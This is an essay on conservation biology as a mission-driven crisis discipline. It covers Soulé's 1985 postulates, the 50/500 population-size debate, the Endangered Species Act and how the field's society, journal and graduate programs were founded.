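# Conservation Biology as a Mission-Driven Crisis Discipline

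## What conservation biology studies, and the ideas it inherited

Conservation biology is the science of why species and their habitats disappear, and of what people can do to keep them. It became a field of its own in the mid-1980s, and its members gave it a practical goal from the start. Meine, Soulé and Noss (2006), in *A Mission-Driven Discipline*, describe that goal as protecting the Earth's biological diversity and making it last. (Michael Soulé, the second of the three, was the biologist who in 1985 called the field a "crisis discipline", one whose practitioners must act before they know all the facts.)

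A typical question in conservation biology is how large a reserve must be to keep its large predators. Lions, wolves and tigers live sparsely over large areas, so a shrinking reserve becomes too small for them before it becomes too small for most other animals. According to *Lion and spotted hyena distributions within a buffer area*, more than 60% of large carnivore species face extinction, and lions now live on 8% of their former range.

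The quickest way to estimate how much land a population needs is to divide the number of animals, $N$, by their density, $D$, which gives the area $A = N/D$. For example, at an invented density of five leopards per 100 square kilometres, fifty leopards need 1,000 square kilometres. In *Clouded leopards, the secretive top-carnivore of South-East Asian rainforests*, biologists estimated the density of leopards in one reserve in Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, set fifty animals as the smallest population they would count on, and calculated how much land fifty would need. They excluded smaller reserves from their analysis.

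The figure of fifty is based on genetics. In a small population relatives end up mating, and this inbreeding reduced the Florida panther's fertility. A population of effective size $N_e$ loses a fraction $1/(2N_e)$ of its heterozygosity, a measure of genetic variation, in each generation. At $N_e = 50$ the loss is 1%, which animal breeders had found their stock could tolerate for a while. But $N_e$ is the size of an idealized population that would lose variation at the same rate, and it is nearly always smaller than the head count, so fifty leopards in a forest are probably fewer than the rule requires. Populations this small are also vulnerable to chance, since a drought or a run of male births can wipe them out.

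Biologists call a population viable if it is large enough to have a good chance of lasting a long time, but someone has to choose the probability and the time span. *Rewilding the world's large carnivores* relied on estimates of "critical reserve size", the area at which a species has a 50% chance of persisting. With the same data, a 95% chance would require a much larger reserve.

Woodroffe and Ginsberg (1998), in *Edge effects and the extinction of populations inside protected areas*, found that population size was a poor predictor of which large carnivores vanished from reserves. Most of the deaths came from conflict with people at the reserve borders, and wide-ranging species were the most likely to disappear, whatever their numbers. Reserve area still matters on this account, partly because a larger reserve has less border relative to its area.

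Extinction risk in reserves, first studied as a question of area, depends at least as much on herders and poachers. *Creating Larger and Better Connected Protected Areas* reports model results for southern Africa that show both effects. The risk of extinction for cheetahs fell from 73% in small reserves to 10% in large, connected ones. For leopards without poaching, the risk was only 3% even in small reserves. Under the heavier of two poaching scenarios, it rose to 99% in small reserves and was still about 80% in the largest. There are exceptions, such as the Asiatic lions that persist in India's Gir Forest despite heavy human activity.

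### Biodiversity

Most of the problems conservation biologists work on begin with habitat loss. People turn forest, marsh or grassland into farms and towns, and the animals and plants that lived there have nowhere else to go. The danger is greatest for endemic species, which are found in only one place. If a frog species lives only on one forested hill, clearing that hill will drive it extinct.

Conservation biologists use the word "biodiversity" for everything they want to conserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) dates the word to a forum held by the Smithsonian Institution and the National Academy of Sciences in September 1986 and attended by some 14,000 people. Walter Rosen, who probably coined it, joked that he had only taken the "logical" out of "biological".

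In the standard textbook sense, biodiversity is variation at every level of life, from the genes within a species to whole ecosystems. The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar objects that this makes everything biological a goal of conservation, which is no help to someone with a budget for one park. So biologists measure something narrower. The plainest measure is species richness, the number of species in a place. A second is evenness, how equally the individuals divide among those species. If $p_i$ is the share of individuals that belong to species $i$, and there are $S$ species, then

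$$H' = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad J' = \frac{H'}{\ln S}.$$

A community of two species with 500 animals each has an evenness $J'$ of 1. If one species has 300 animals and the other has 700, evenness falls to about 0.88, although richness is the same.

Nobody can count even the species across a whole region, so planners use soil, vegetation or rainfall as stand-ins. Sarkar proposes defining biodiversity as whatever the procedures for choosing reserves maximize. Critics answer that such a procedure could then never be wrong, just as a thermometer could never be wrong if temperature were defined as whatever it displays. The historian David Takacs describes the word "biodiversity" as a rallying cry that biologists use to point to a crisis and attach a set of values to nature. Having one term for both measurement and advocacy is useful, but it makes it harder to tell which of the two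 a biologist is doing.

### Three inheritances

The oldest of the field's traditions is resource management, which treated forests, fisheries and game as resources for human use. Gifford Pinchot, the first chief of the US Forest Service, wanted the national forests run for "the greatest good of the greatest number in the long run", by which he meant a lasting supply of timber, water and grazing. Fisheries scientists expressed the same aim mathematically. If a stock of $N$ fish grows at the rate $rN(1 - N/K)$, where $r$ is the maximum growth rate per fish and $K$ is the most fish the water can support, growth peaks when the stock stands at $K/2$. A fleet can then take $rK/4$ a year indefinitely. In principle this calculation gives the right catch, though real stocks have often departed from the model. It leaves out fish that nobody wants to eat.

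John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club in 1892, thought wild places were worth preserving whether or not people used them. He fell out with Pinchot over a plan to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite National Park to create a reservoir for San Francisco. Congress approved the dam in 1913. Aldo Leopold belongs to both camps. He trained as a forester, wrote the standard textbook on game management, and as a young man shot wolves because he believed that fewer wolves would mean more deer. *A Sand County Almanac*, published in 1949, a year after his death, describes how he came to abandon that belief. It also sets out his "land ethic", which holds that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the community of living things, of which people are ordinary members. Many conservation biologists still take their ethics from that book.

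Conservation biology took the theory of island biogeography from academic biology. Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson, who published it in 1967, treated the number of species on an island as a balance between arrivals and extinctions. A large island holds bigger populations, so fewer of them die out, and an island near the mainland gets more arrivals. Biologists soon noticed that a reserve surrounded by farmland is a kind of island. *Rewilding in the face of climate change* traces the usual rules of reserve design to this idea, through Jared Diamond's summary of it: reserves work better when they are bigger, better connected and rounder. Soulé and Noss later added that a network large enough for the big carnivores should also hold the species that need less room. The figure of fifty leopards came from population genetics, which provided the calculations of inbreeding.

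A forester, a follower of Muir and an island biogeographer might all support the same park for different reasons, but only the biogeographer's theory does not address whether the park should exist. The founders of conservation biology adopted both this theory and Leopold's ethic. Meine and colleagues call the result both a continuation and a "radical reconfiguration" of the older relationship between science and conservation.

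### The Endangered Species Act

In the United States, much of this science reaches officials and judges because of the Endangered Species Act, which is older than the discipline. President Nixon signed the Act in 1973 with support from both parties. In the Act's opening findings, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Congressional findings and declaration of purposes and policy*, Congress blamed past extinctions on economic growth "untempered by adequate concern and conservation".

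The process starts with listing. The Secretary of the Interior, or of Commerce for most marine life, decides whether a species is endangered or threatened, the less serious category. Any interested person can petition for a listing. The Secretary should respond within 90 days on whether the petition has substance. If it does, the Secretary must make a decision within twelve months of receiving the petition, and can decide that the species deserves listing but has to wait behind others. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 4. Determination of Endangered Species and Threatened Species* gives five grounds for listing, which are loss of habitat, overuse, disease or predation, weak existing regulation, and anything else that threatens survival. The Secretary must decide "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available", so the cost of a listing is not supposed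 to count. Congress added the word "solely" in 1982, according to the notes to the statute at Counsel Stack.

Congress required the decision to list a species to be based on science alone, but it allowed cost to count in deciding where to protect the species. When listing a species, the Secretary normally also designates critical habitat, which is land or water with features essential to the species' conservation. The Secretary must consider the economic impact of the designation and may leave out an area if the benefits of excluding it outweigh those of including it, unless leaving it out would cause the species' extinction.

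Once a species is listed, section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to make sure that whatever it does, funds or permits is not likely to jeopardize the species or ruin its critical habitat. If a project might do either, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. Biologists there write an opinion, and if they expect jeopardy, they must propose "reasonable and prudent alternatives" where any exist. The Act separately forbids anyone, including private landowners, to "take" an endangered animal, a term that covers killing, trapping and harming.

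"Best available" is an unusual standard for scientists, who can usually say that the data are not good enough yet. The Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Act Review* interprets it as the data that exist when the Service makes its decision. An official who has only two thin surveys of a rare owl must therefore use them to decide. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that the requirement for sound science can mean different things to different people, and listed the spotted owl among the cases where protection had led to economic and social disputes.

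In 1978 Congress also created a seven-member committee, nicknamed the God Squad, that can exempt a project from section 7. Its members are the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and someone from the affected state. Under the terms set out in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, five members must vote in favour. They must find that no reasonable alternative exists, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of the alternatives that would spare the species, that the project matters regionally or nationally, and that nobody has already committed resources irreversibly. They must also order measures to limit the damage.

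The committee granted only two exemptions by this route, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The second was for logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. On March 31, 2026, the committee granted another, for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico, under a previously unused clause that requires an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. The committee concluded that the usual tests did not apply but kept existing protective measures in force, according to its order in the Federal Register, *Endangered Species Committee* (2026). A year earlier, government biologists had found that, without precautions, the drilling could jeopardize Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain.

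### Facts, values and advocacy

For about fifty years, federal rules under the Act counted habitat destruction as a form of "harm" to a protected animal. In July 2026 the Trump administration repealed that definition. Conservation groups sued within days, and twenty states sued in September (Reuters, *A timeline of Trump administration moves to weaken endangered species protections*, 2026). The Department of Justice was still defending the repeal in October (Fortozo, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, 2026).

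Both sides appeal to science. In the announcement by the Department of the Interior (2026), the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service promised to protect wildlife with "Gold Standard Science". The plaintiffs' press release, Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America's Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026), accuses the government of contradicting all scientific and legal understanding of habitat. But much of the dispute is not scientific. Field evidence can settle whether owls die when loggers fell their forest, but not whether a landowner should bear the cost of keeping the forest, which is a normative question, one about what ought to happen. What Congress meant by "harm" is a legal question. The Department's case rests on a Supreme Court ruling and on the burden to landowners, and its announcement contains no biological finding.

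Policy advocacy here means support for a particular policy or class of policies. A biologist who reports that owls decline as old forest shrinks becomes an advocate by adding that the government should restore the old definition of harm. Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, both reports facts and advocates policy within a few paragraphs. Bittel writes that only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed since 1973 have gone extinct, thanks in part to the habitat protection now under attack. The count and the credit given to habitat protection are both factual claims, but the second is much harder to establish because it depends on how many species would have died out without the law.

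Scientists disagree about whether a colleague who advocates is still doing science. In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for what scientists say and do to distinguish science from everything else, often when money or authority is at stake. His best-known example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public in Victorian London. Tyndall presented science as practical and grounded in experiment when he was competing with the clergy. Engineers could claim to be more practical still, so he distinguished science from their work by describing it as pure inquiry that needed no use to justify it. Biologists' claims that advocacy lies outside or inside science may similarly depend on whom they are arguing against.

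Since its founding, conservation biology has faced the question of whether a science can declare a cause and still be trusted on the facts. For example, National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) cites an estimate that the Act has saved almost 300 species from extinction. The estimate appeared in a scientific journal, and it comes from the Center for Biological Diversity, which is also suing to defend the Act's rules. It may be perfectly sound, but a reader who knows where it came from might discount it unfairly, and a researcher who wants the law to survive might lean towards the higher number without noticing. These are separate risks, so evidence about whether advocacy reduces the audience's trust does not settle whether it biases the research.

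## Soulé's 1985 argument for a crisis discipline with stated values

Conservation biology's mission was part of its first definition. In *What is Conservation Biology?*, published in the December issue of *BioScience*, Soulé (1985) described a new field that would supply "principles and tools for preserving biological diversity". In the opening paragraph, he wrote that ethical norms are a genuine part of the field, as they are of every discipline that has a mission or responds to a crisis. He then listed the field's assumptions about nature separately from its values.

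Soulé wrote that people in a crisis discipline have to use intuition as well as information, because they cannot wait for all the facts. He thought conservation biology is to ecology what surgery is to physiology, or war to political science. A surgeon with a bleeding patient has to act immediately, while a physiologist can leave a question open for years. The analogy with surgery is weaker in one respect, because surgeons operate on many similar patients and soon find out who lived, which corrects their intuition. Someone who draws the boundary of a park may do it only once, and may retire before anyone knows whether the park was large enough.

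Soulé also drew a diagram comparing conservation biology with cancer biology. Both take methods from many other fields, including some outside biology. He used a dashed line for the border between pure and applied research because he considered it artificial. The choice of cancer probably means little. In an April 2019 interview, Soulé guessed that he had picked it because both names start with C (Sridhar 2021, *Revisiting Soule 1985*). Later writers took the comparison with medicine more seriously and used it to defend advocacy by scientists.

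Soulé's main example came from the western half of New Guinea, which Indonesia then called Irian Jaya. Loggers and settlers were moving in quickly, and the government decided to create a system of national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest recommended areas. The planners included them anyway because they thought the areas probably held endemic species, and later expeditions confirmed this. The government fixed the boundaries in 1981. By 1985, development around the parks had ruled out all but minor changes.

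This example supports acting quickly, because logging would have finished before a survey did. But it is a single success, which Soulé had heard about from Jared Diamond, and it doesn't show how often such guesses fail. The development that made delay dangerous would also have made a badly placed boundary hard to correct.

Soulé thought urgency applied only to biologists' decisions and did not excuse them from research. He wrote that nobody could understand a complex natural system without studying its parts, and that the field's concern was the long-term survival of whole systems.

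### What Soulé assumed about nature

Soulé called his four assumptions about how nature works "functional postulates". They rest on a mix of evidence, theory and intuition, and he expected biologists to refine them.

The first is that many of the species in a natural community evolved together. An insect may feed on only one kind of plant, so the loss of one plant species can cause dozens or even hundreds of small species to die out too. Losing a major predator or a tree that many animals feed on can start a chain of further extinctions. Soulé thought the evidence was generally against the rival view that communities assemble at random, though he conceded that biologists often could not show that competition had shaped groups of similar species.

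The second is that many ecological processes break down when an area is too small, and that other forces take over when it is very large. In a small forest, one storm can flatten every patch of old trees that a bird nests in, while in a large forest some patches will probably survive. Soulé granted that several small reserves can hold as many species as one large one, but said species die out faster in the small ones.

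According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conservation scientists Peter Kareiva and Michelle Marvier have since argued that nature is much less fragile than this tradition assumes. They point to cases such as forests that grew back after clearing and corals that returned to a reef after a hydrogen bomb test. Critics replied that some damage is permanent. A few recoveries cannot refute a claim about "many" processes, but they make it harder to assume a threshold where nobody has measured one.

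The third postulate is that below some population size, chance matters more than how well the animals suit their surroundings. Soulé wrote that the risk of extinction from chance variation in births and deaths rises steeply at between 10 and 30 individuals. This is because accidents such as all the young being the same sex become much more likely in small populations. If a population produces five young in a year, the chance of this is one in sixteen, but with twenty young it is about one in 500,000. Soulé also wrote that inbreeding steadily damages populations with an effective size below 50 to 100, and that those below a few hundred gradually lose genetic variation.

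The fourth is that a nature reserve cannot keep large, rare animals in balance by itself. Like a small, remote island, it loses species faster than others arrive, and it is too small for new ones to evolve. Managers therefore have to move animals between reserves, which also stops the separate populations from diverging into new species. Woodroffe and Ginsberg found that people at the borders kill many of the large carnivores in reserves, which is another cause of extinction that moving animals does not remove.

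### The dispute over 50 and 500

Biologists have argued longest over the minimum population sizes based on genetics. In 1980, Soulé and the geneticist Ian Franklin both proposed that an effective population size of 50 was enough for the short term, and Franklin proposed 500 for the long term. Managers came to call these two figures the "50/500 rule".

The two figures answer different questions, as Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?*, explain (an MVP is a minimum viable population). Animal breeders had run into trouble when inbreeding rose by 2% to 3% in a generation, so Franklin held wild animals to the 1% that goes with an effective size of 50. For the long term he asked when mutation would replace genetic variation as fast as chance removed it. If $V_A$ is the heritable variation in a trait and $V_m$ is what mutation adds in each generation, the two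 balance when

$$V_m = \frac{V_A}{2N_e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N_e = \frac{V_A}{2V_m}.$$

An effective size of 500 means that mutation restores a thousandth of the variation per generation. Franklin based his mutation rate on counts of abdominal bristles in fruit flies.

Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, argued that both numbers were too low. Their case against 50 is easy to follow with the usual formulas. After $t$ generations, inbreeding $F$ and the share of fitness that remains are

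$$F = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t, \qquad \frac{W}{W_0} = e^{-BF},$$

where $B$ measures the harmful recessive genes that the animals carry. Five generations at an effective size of 50 bring $F$ to about 0.05. Research on wild species suggests a $B$ of about 6, so fitness falls by some 26%. In one experiment with a wildflower, a rise of 5% in inbreeding raised the share of populations that died out from 25% to 69%.

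Frankham and colleagues proposed that managers should tolerate a 10% loss of fitness over five generations. That requires an effective population size of 142, but they recommended "at least 100" because the data were limited and because natural selection may remove some harmful genes as inbreeding exposes them. At 100, the formula still gives a loss of about 14%, so their recommendation meets their standard only if selection removes enough of these genes. *Dynamics of Deleterious Mutations and Purifying Selection in Small Population Isolates* (2025) casts some doubt on that. Selection removed harmful genes from the study's inbred populations, but too slowly to stop them from accumulating. The study counted genes and did not measure how well the animals survived.

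Frankham and colleagues wanted to raise the long-term figure from 500 to 1,000. They argued that a population adapts through survival and reproduction, which behave differently from the bristle data behind the 500 figure. Franklin, Jamieson and Allendorf defended the old figures, and Frankham (2014) replied that even doubling them was conservative.

Jamieson and Allendorf objected instead to treating an effective population size of 500 as the line below which a species is doomed. Effective size averages roughly a tenth of the head count, so some researchers had turned 500 into a minimum of 5,000 animals and warned that agencies aiming for a few hundred might be managing for extinction. But a population with an effective size below 500 takes many generations to lose its ability to adapt, and most endangered species face more immediate threats.

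One example is the South Island saddleback, a New Zealand bird that nests near the ground. The mainland birds had far more genetic variation than those on a remote island, but they died out first because rats and stoats reached them first. When rats reached the island in the early 1960s, conservationists moved 36 birds to two rat-free islets, and the rest of the population died out. There are now more than 2,000 saddlebacks. The rescue shows that rats were a more urgent problem for the island birds than low genetic variation, though a single case can't show that 36 founders are usually enough.

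Estimates that include more dangers than inbreeding are much higher. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a median of 5,816 adults for 102 vertebrate populations. This is compatible with Soulé's figure of 10 to 30, which covers only chance variation in births and deaths. He noted in 1985 that including environmental changes led to very large estimates.

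In 2022 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity made the share of populations with an effective size above 500 a headline indicator of progress, as Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*. Few countries can afford genetic tests on hundreds of populations, so they may estimate effective size from head counts. These estimates can be badly wrong. The geneticist Sewall Wright calculated that a breed of nearly 700 horses had an effective size of about two dozen, because breeders favoured a few popular stallions. Researchers also dispute whether effective size is a sufficient measure, since it predicts heterozygosity but gives too little information about how many variants of each gene survive. Hoban, Forester and colleagues (2026) suggest ways to fill that gap in *Ne Does Not Provide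 Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation*.

Frankham and colleagues cite Soulé's crisis idea in defence of keeping such a crude rule. When a parcel of land comes up for sale, a manager has to decide quickly, and without a rule of thumb the decision usually goes to officials who use no science. This is a good reason to have a rule, but it does not help anyone choose between 50 and 100. That choice is partly a value judgement, since no experiment can establish that a 10% loss of fitness is tolerable.

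### What Soulé valued

Soulé's other list consists of "normative postulates", which are statements of value. He believed that most conservationists and many biologists shared them.

Soulé began with "Diversity of organisms is good", and added that people can accept or reject such a statement but cannot test or prove it. He speculated that people are born liking variety, and pointed to the crowds at American zoos and national parks, though not as proof.

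Soulé wrote that this value implies that the untimely extinction of populations and species is bad. He specified "untimely" because he did not object to natural extinction, which evolution normally offsets with new species. But he thought that few, if any, of the hundreds of vertebrate extinctions of the last few centuries were natural.

He did not extend this concern to individual animals. He wrote that a biologist sees an abandoned fledgling as natural selection at work, and that rescuing the bird does nothing for its species. He made an exception for very small populations, where one animal's genes might matter. He did not approve of cruelty, but he thought conservation and animal welfare were distinct ideas and should stay politically separate. In 2019 he told Sridhar that he felt this more strongly than before, and ranked the survival of biodiversity above the suffering of individuals.

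The ranking has practical consequences. In 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a strategy that permits killing about 470,000 barred owls over thirty years because they are displacing the northern spotted owl. Soulé's principles allow this if it helps the spotted owl. The compassionate conservation movement gives moral weight to each animal and generally rejects such killing. *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology* contrasts the movement's principles with Soulé's.

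Soulé's next value, "Ecological complexity is good", expressed a preference for wilderness over gardens. He observed that many cities have more kinds of trees than the habitat they replaced, but that the world as a whole loses variety because the same roses and bougainvilleas grow in Athens, Sydney and San Diego. He acknowledged the limits of this argument too. Even if ecologists proved that losing species turns land into desert, he wrote, it would not follow that deserts are bad.

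He then stated that evolution is good, since life owes its existence and variety to it, and that people may therefore have a duty to let it continue in as many undisturbed habitats as possible. His last claim, which he called the most fundamental, was that biotic diversity has intrinsic value. This value does not depend on how useful the diversity is to people, and people can neither confer it nor take it away.

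By 2019 he had changed his mind about that last claim, though he kept the other three. He told Sridhar that he doubted intrinsic value existed, and that the value of diversity was intrinsic "to our way of thinking, not to nature". Whether conservation needs intrinsic value is a separate dispute, but Soulé's practical advice doesn't depend on the claim he dropped, because anyone who thinks untimely extinction is bad, for whatever reason, has grounds to prevent it.

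### From postulates to a recommendation

Suppose that a new road splits a herd of wild sheep into two groups, each with an effective size of 20. Soulé's postulate about small populations predicts that inbreeding will harm both. This prediction alone doesn't determine what to do, since someone who wanted the sheep gone could use it as a reason to leave them alone. Together with the value judgement that untimely extinction is bad, it is a reason to build a crossing over the road. The biology is also needed to judge whether a crossing would do more good than, say, a vaccine.

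A highway engineer who opposes the crossing might be disputing either premise, and more data on inbreeding will help only if the engineer disputes the biological one.

Both premises together give a reason to build the crossing, but they don't settle whether to build it. Soulé wrote that anyone recommending a park should consider indigenous peoples, the local economy and the logging profits the country would give up. His postulates include the claim that diversity is good, but no rule for weighing a species against these other concerns.

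### When to act and when to wait

An invented numerical example shows what "crisis" has to mean before it justifies haste. Protecting a forest counts as a loss of 10 units, and losing its species counts as a loss of 100. The threat has a 0.2 probability of being real. A perfect study would reveal whether it is, but the answer has a 0.5 probability of coming too late.

Acting now costs 10. If officials wait and the threat is imaginary, they pay nothing. If it is real, they lose 100 when the study is late and pay 10 for protection when it is on time. The average cost of waiting is

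$$0.2 \times (0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 10) = 11.$$

So they should act. If the probability of a late answer is 0.4, waiting costs $0.2 \times (0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 10) = 9.2$, and they should wait. In general, with protection cost $C$, loss $L$, probability $p$ that the threat is real and probability $q$ that the study is late, acting is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{C(1-p)}{p(L-C)},$$

which in this example is about 0.44.

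The possibility of a terrible loss is not enough to justify acting before a study is done. If the threat has less than a 10% chance of being real, waiting is better even when the study is certain to be late, because the average loss is smaller than the cost of protection. Haste also makes little sense when a species is declining over forty years and a study would take two. The case for haste was much stronger in the Indonesian parks, where almost any survey would have been late. It was also much stronger for the saddlebacks, because conservationists already knew what rats did to them and had nothing to gain from a study.

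The break-even probability of a late answer does depend on the size of the loss, though, and drops to about 4% if losing the species counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. Someone who regards every extinction as an infinite loss would hardly ever wait for evidence, and would have no way to choose between two species when there was money for only one. The 100 in the example is a value judgement, and Soulé's postulates do not supply the number.

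The case for acting early also depends on whether officials can reverse their decision. Suppose they protect the forest while the study continues, and can recover half the cost if the threat turns out not to be real. Acting now then costs 6 on average, and is better than waiting once the chance of a late answer exceeds about 22%. A temporary logging ban is therefore easier to justify before the study ends than a permanent park that displaces a village.

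### Criticism of the crisis idea

This calculation assumes that the probabilities are known, and often they aren't. If experts can say only that the chance of a real threat is between 10% and 40%, the break-even chance of a late study ranges from 100% down to 17%, which is too wide a range to settle the decision.

Stirling and Burgman (2021), in *Strengthening conservation science as a crisis discipline by addressing challenges of precaution*, think conservation scientists too often hide this problem behind exact numbers. They accept that the field is a crisis discipline but object to how its members practise it. When scientists cannot estimate the odds, Stirling and Burgman recommend the precautionary principle, which allows people to act against a serious and irreversible threat without full scientific knowledge. They say precaution means comparing the drawbacks of every option, including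 those that powerful people prefer, and bringing in more kinds of expertise to do so. They reject the description, common among the principle's opponents, of precaution as a demand for zero risk.

They also argue that colleagues praise scientists for proper scepticism when they resist a new result, even if the result turns out to be true, but often ridicule those who back a result that proves false. An ambitious biologist therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a possible decline until the evidence is strong, although missing a real decline may be the worse mistake.

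Soulé said that a crisis discipline needs intuition, but he did not say whose. According to Stirling and Burgman, in practice it often comes from an eminent scientist who has access to a minister and whose judgement outsiders find hard to challenge. They cite research in which diverse groups made better forecasts than the best-credentialed individuals. They want journals to hide authors' names from reviewers, funders to require open data, and universities to stop ranking scientists by personal citations. In one survey of environmental scientists, 98% thought publicly funded results should be public property, but only 36% said they shared their data.

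The advice about groups is the best-supported part of the argument. The wider claim, that competition between scientists weakens the response to crises, relies more on general studies of how science works than on particular conservation decisions. Consulting more people also takes time, so in the example above it is worth doing if it improves the estimate of the threat by more than it raises the chance of acting too late.

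A more basic objection is that the loss of species is no longer a crisis in Soulé's sense, because it has lasted for decades, whereas surgery ends. Malavasi (2025), in *Beyond crisis and grief*, argues that constant urgency leads conservationists to treat symptoms while causes such as trade and patterns of consumption continue, and that people come to accept the decline after enough failed rescues. Malavasi describes how this resignation might develop but does not measure how common it is or compare it with what would happen under a calmer approach. The point about repeated emergencies is stronger. Conservationists who always act first may never find out which of their actions work. The calculation above misses this problem because it treats each decision as the only one, and so leaves out what a study of the first forest could teach about the next fifty.

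Soulé's term is still used despite these objections. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* uses it while calling on scientists to look for threats before they become urgent.

Soulé would have changed little in the definition. He told Sridhar that he would now give more weight to climate change, technology and the hostility of politicians. He also said that conservation scientists had been optimists in 1985 and no longer were. It bothered him that the field had become "more of a career path, rather than a passion", a way to get a job and publish papers. He thought this was inevitable, and he did not regret helping to start the field.

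## How the founders built a society, a journal and graduate programs

When Soulé's article appeared in December 1985, conservation biology was mostly a new name for work that geneticists, ecologists and zookeepers were already doing. Soulé had telephoned the ecologist Stuart Pimm to invite him to a meeting on conservation, held in Michigan that spring. When Pimm asked what conservation was, Soulé answered, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!" according to Pimm's recollection in *The Soul(é) of Conservation*.

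To build a career in conservation biology, a young biologist needed a journal to publish in, a society to represent the field and universities that gave degrees in it. The founders had all three in place within about ten years.

### From San Diego to Bozeman

On sabbatical in Australia in 1974, Soulé visited the plant geneticist Otto Frankel, who suggested that they write a book together about genetics and conservation. According to the historian Curt Meine's chapter in Sodhi and Ehrlich's *Conservation Biology for All* (2010), work on that book led Soulé to convene the First International Conference on Conservation Biology in San Diego in September 1978. At a banquet in the Wild Animal Park, he urged the academics, zookeepers and wildlife conservationists who attended to join forces against extinction. The speech drew controversy and criticism, according to *The History and Distinctions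 of Conservation Biology*, but it moved most of the audience.

The guest list made sense because zoos were expanding their breeding programs and zookeepers needed the genetics that Soulé knew. A zoo with six rhinoceroses, for example, has a severe inbreeding problem. Pimm remembers a colleague saying that population genetics was the only theory conservation had.

Soulé and Bruce Wilcox published the proceedings in 1980 as *Conservation Biology: An Evolutionary-Ecological Perspective*. They called the field "mission-oriented" and said it included both pure and applied science. Soulé added the word "crisis" five years later.

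The second conference met at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in May 1985. The philosopher Arne Naess spoke first. During the conference, two committees, led by Jared Diamond and Peter Brussard, considered whether the field needed a society and a journal. After they reported, at about 5 p.m. on May 8, the participants approved by acclamation an informal motion to organize a society and left the work to Soulé. This is Soulé's own account, reprinted in the Society for Conservation Biology's *History of the Society*. The board first met in Washington in March 1986, and the founders filed the papers of incorporation in California that April.

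The National Forum on BioDiversity followed in September 1986. It helped the society's founders a good deal, although they had not arranged it. The organizers broadcast it by satellite, and its proceedings, published in 1988, introduced the new word "biodiversity" to readers who had never heard of the society.

The first issue of *Conservation Biology* came out in May 1987. Its editor was David Ehrenfeld, who had trained in medicine and physiological ecology. In a 1970 textbook he had warned that conservation was unlikely to work without a firm scientific basis, however humane its motives. The society held its first annual meeting from June 23 to 26 that year at Montana State University in Bozeman, and more than 200 people came. Brussard chaired the organizing committee and was the society's first secretary-treasurer. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *SCB Remembers Peter Brussard*,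 Ehrenfeld credits him with guiding the journal through its early crises.

### What the journal, the society and the degrees supplied

The new peer-reviewed journal gave conservation biologists publications that counted when they applied for university jobs. In peer review, an editor sends each manuscript to other specialists, who look for errors and advise on whether to publish it. University hiring committees rely on this review because they usually can't judge for themselves a paper on a subject like the minimum size of an owl population. Researchers could already send such a paper to an ecology journal or to *Biological Conservation*, which had started in England around 1969. But an ecology journal could reject it as too applied, whereas the new journal existed for this kind of work.

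The society says the first issue contained 25 papers, which it traces to the Ann Arbor conference. Many must have been short, since only ten items in that issue cited other work. The number of such items rose from 17 in the first two issues to 83 in two issues from 1996. The society now publishes three journals. A newer one, *Conservation Letters*, received its first impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers, in 2011. *Why I belong to SCB and what I hope SCB will do* (Beier 2011) reports that it ranked second in the discipline, behind *Conservation Biology*.

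Peer review certifies only that a paper meets its reviewers' standards, and this limit matters more in a small field. In 1987, most people qualified to review a paper on conservation biology had helped to found the subject or had studied with someone who did. They could catch a wrong formula but were less well placed to tell an outsider whether the whole approach was sound.

The society spoke for the field and held an annual meeting where geneticists, for example, could meet park managers. In the early years, members also had a simple reason to stay, since that was how they got the printed journal.

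Degree programs created jobs for conservation biologists and trained their successors. Paul Beier, who became the society's president in 2011, wrote that his title, Professor of Conservation Biology, would not exist if the society had not created the discipline. Three general textbooks appeared between 1993 and 1996, so lecturers could teach the subject without assembling a course from journal articles. In 1995 Susan Jacobson and colleagues published descriptions of the graduate programs they could find, and the society turned these into a directory. The Society for Conservation Biology's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an earlier count for the directory of over 60 graduate programs and over 500 professors. The society's *Academic Programs in Conservation Biology* now lists 599 programs at 525 schools, with 2,503 faculty members.

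The true growth is probably less than tenfold, because the older figure covers only graduate programs and the newer one may include others. Universities submit their own entries, so a longer list partly reflects better publicity. The number of professors per program also fell from about eight to about four, which suggests that many of the additions are small programs or incomplete entries. Even so, publicity alone does not easily explain the increase from 500 to 2,500 professors.

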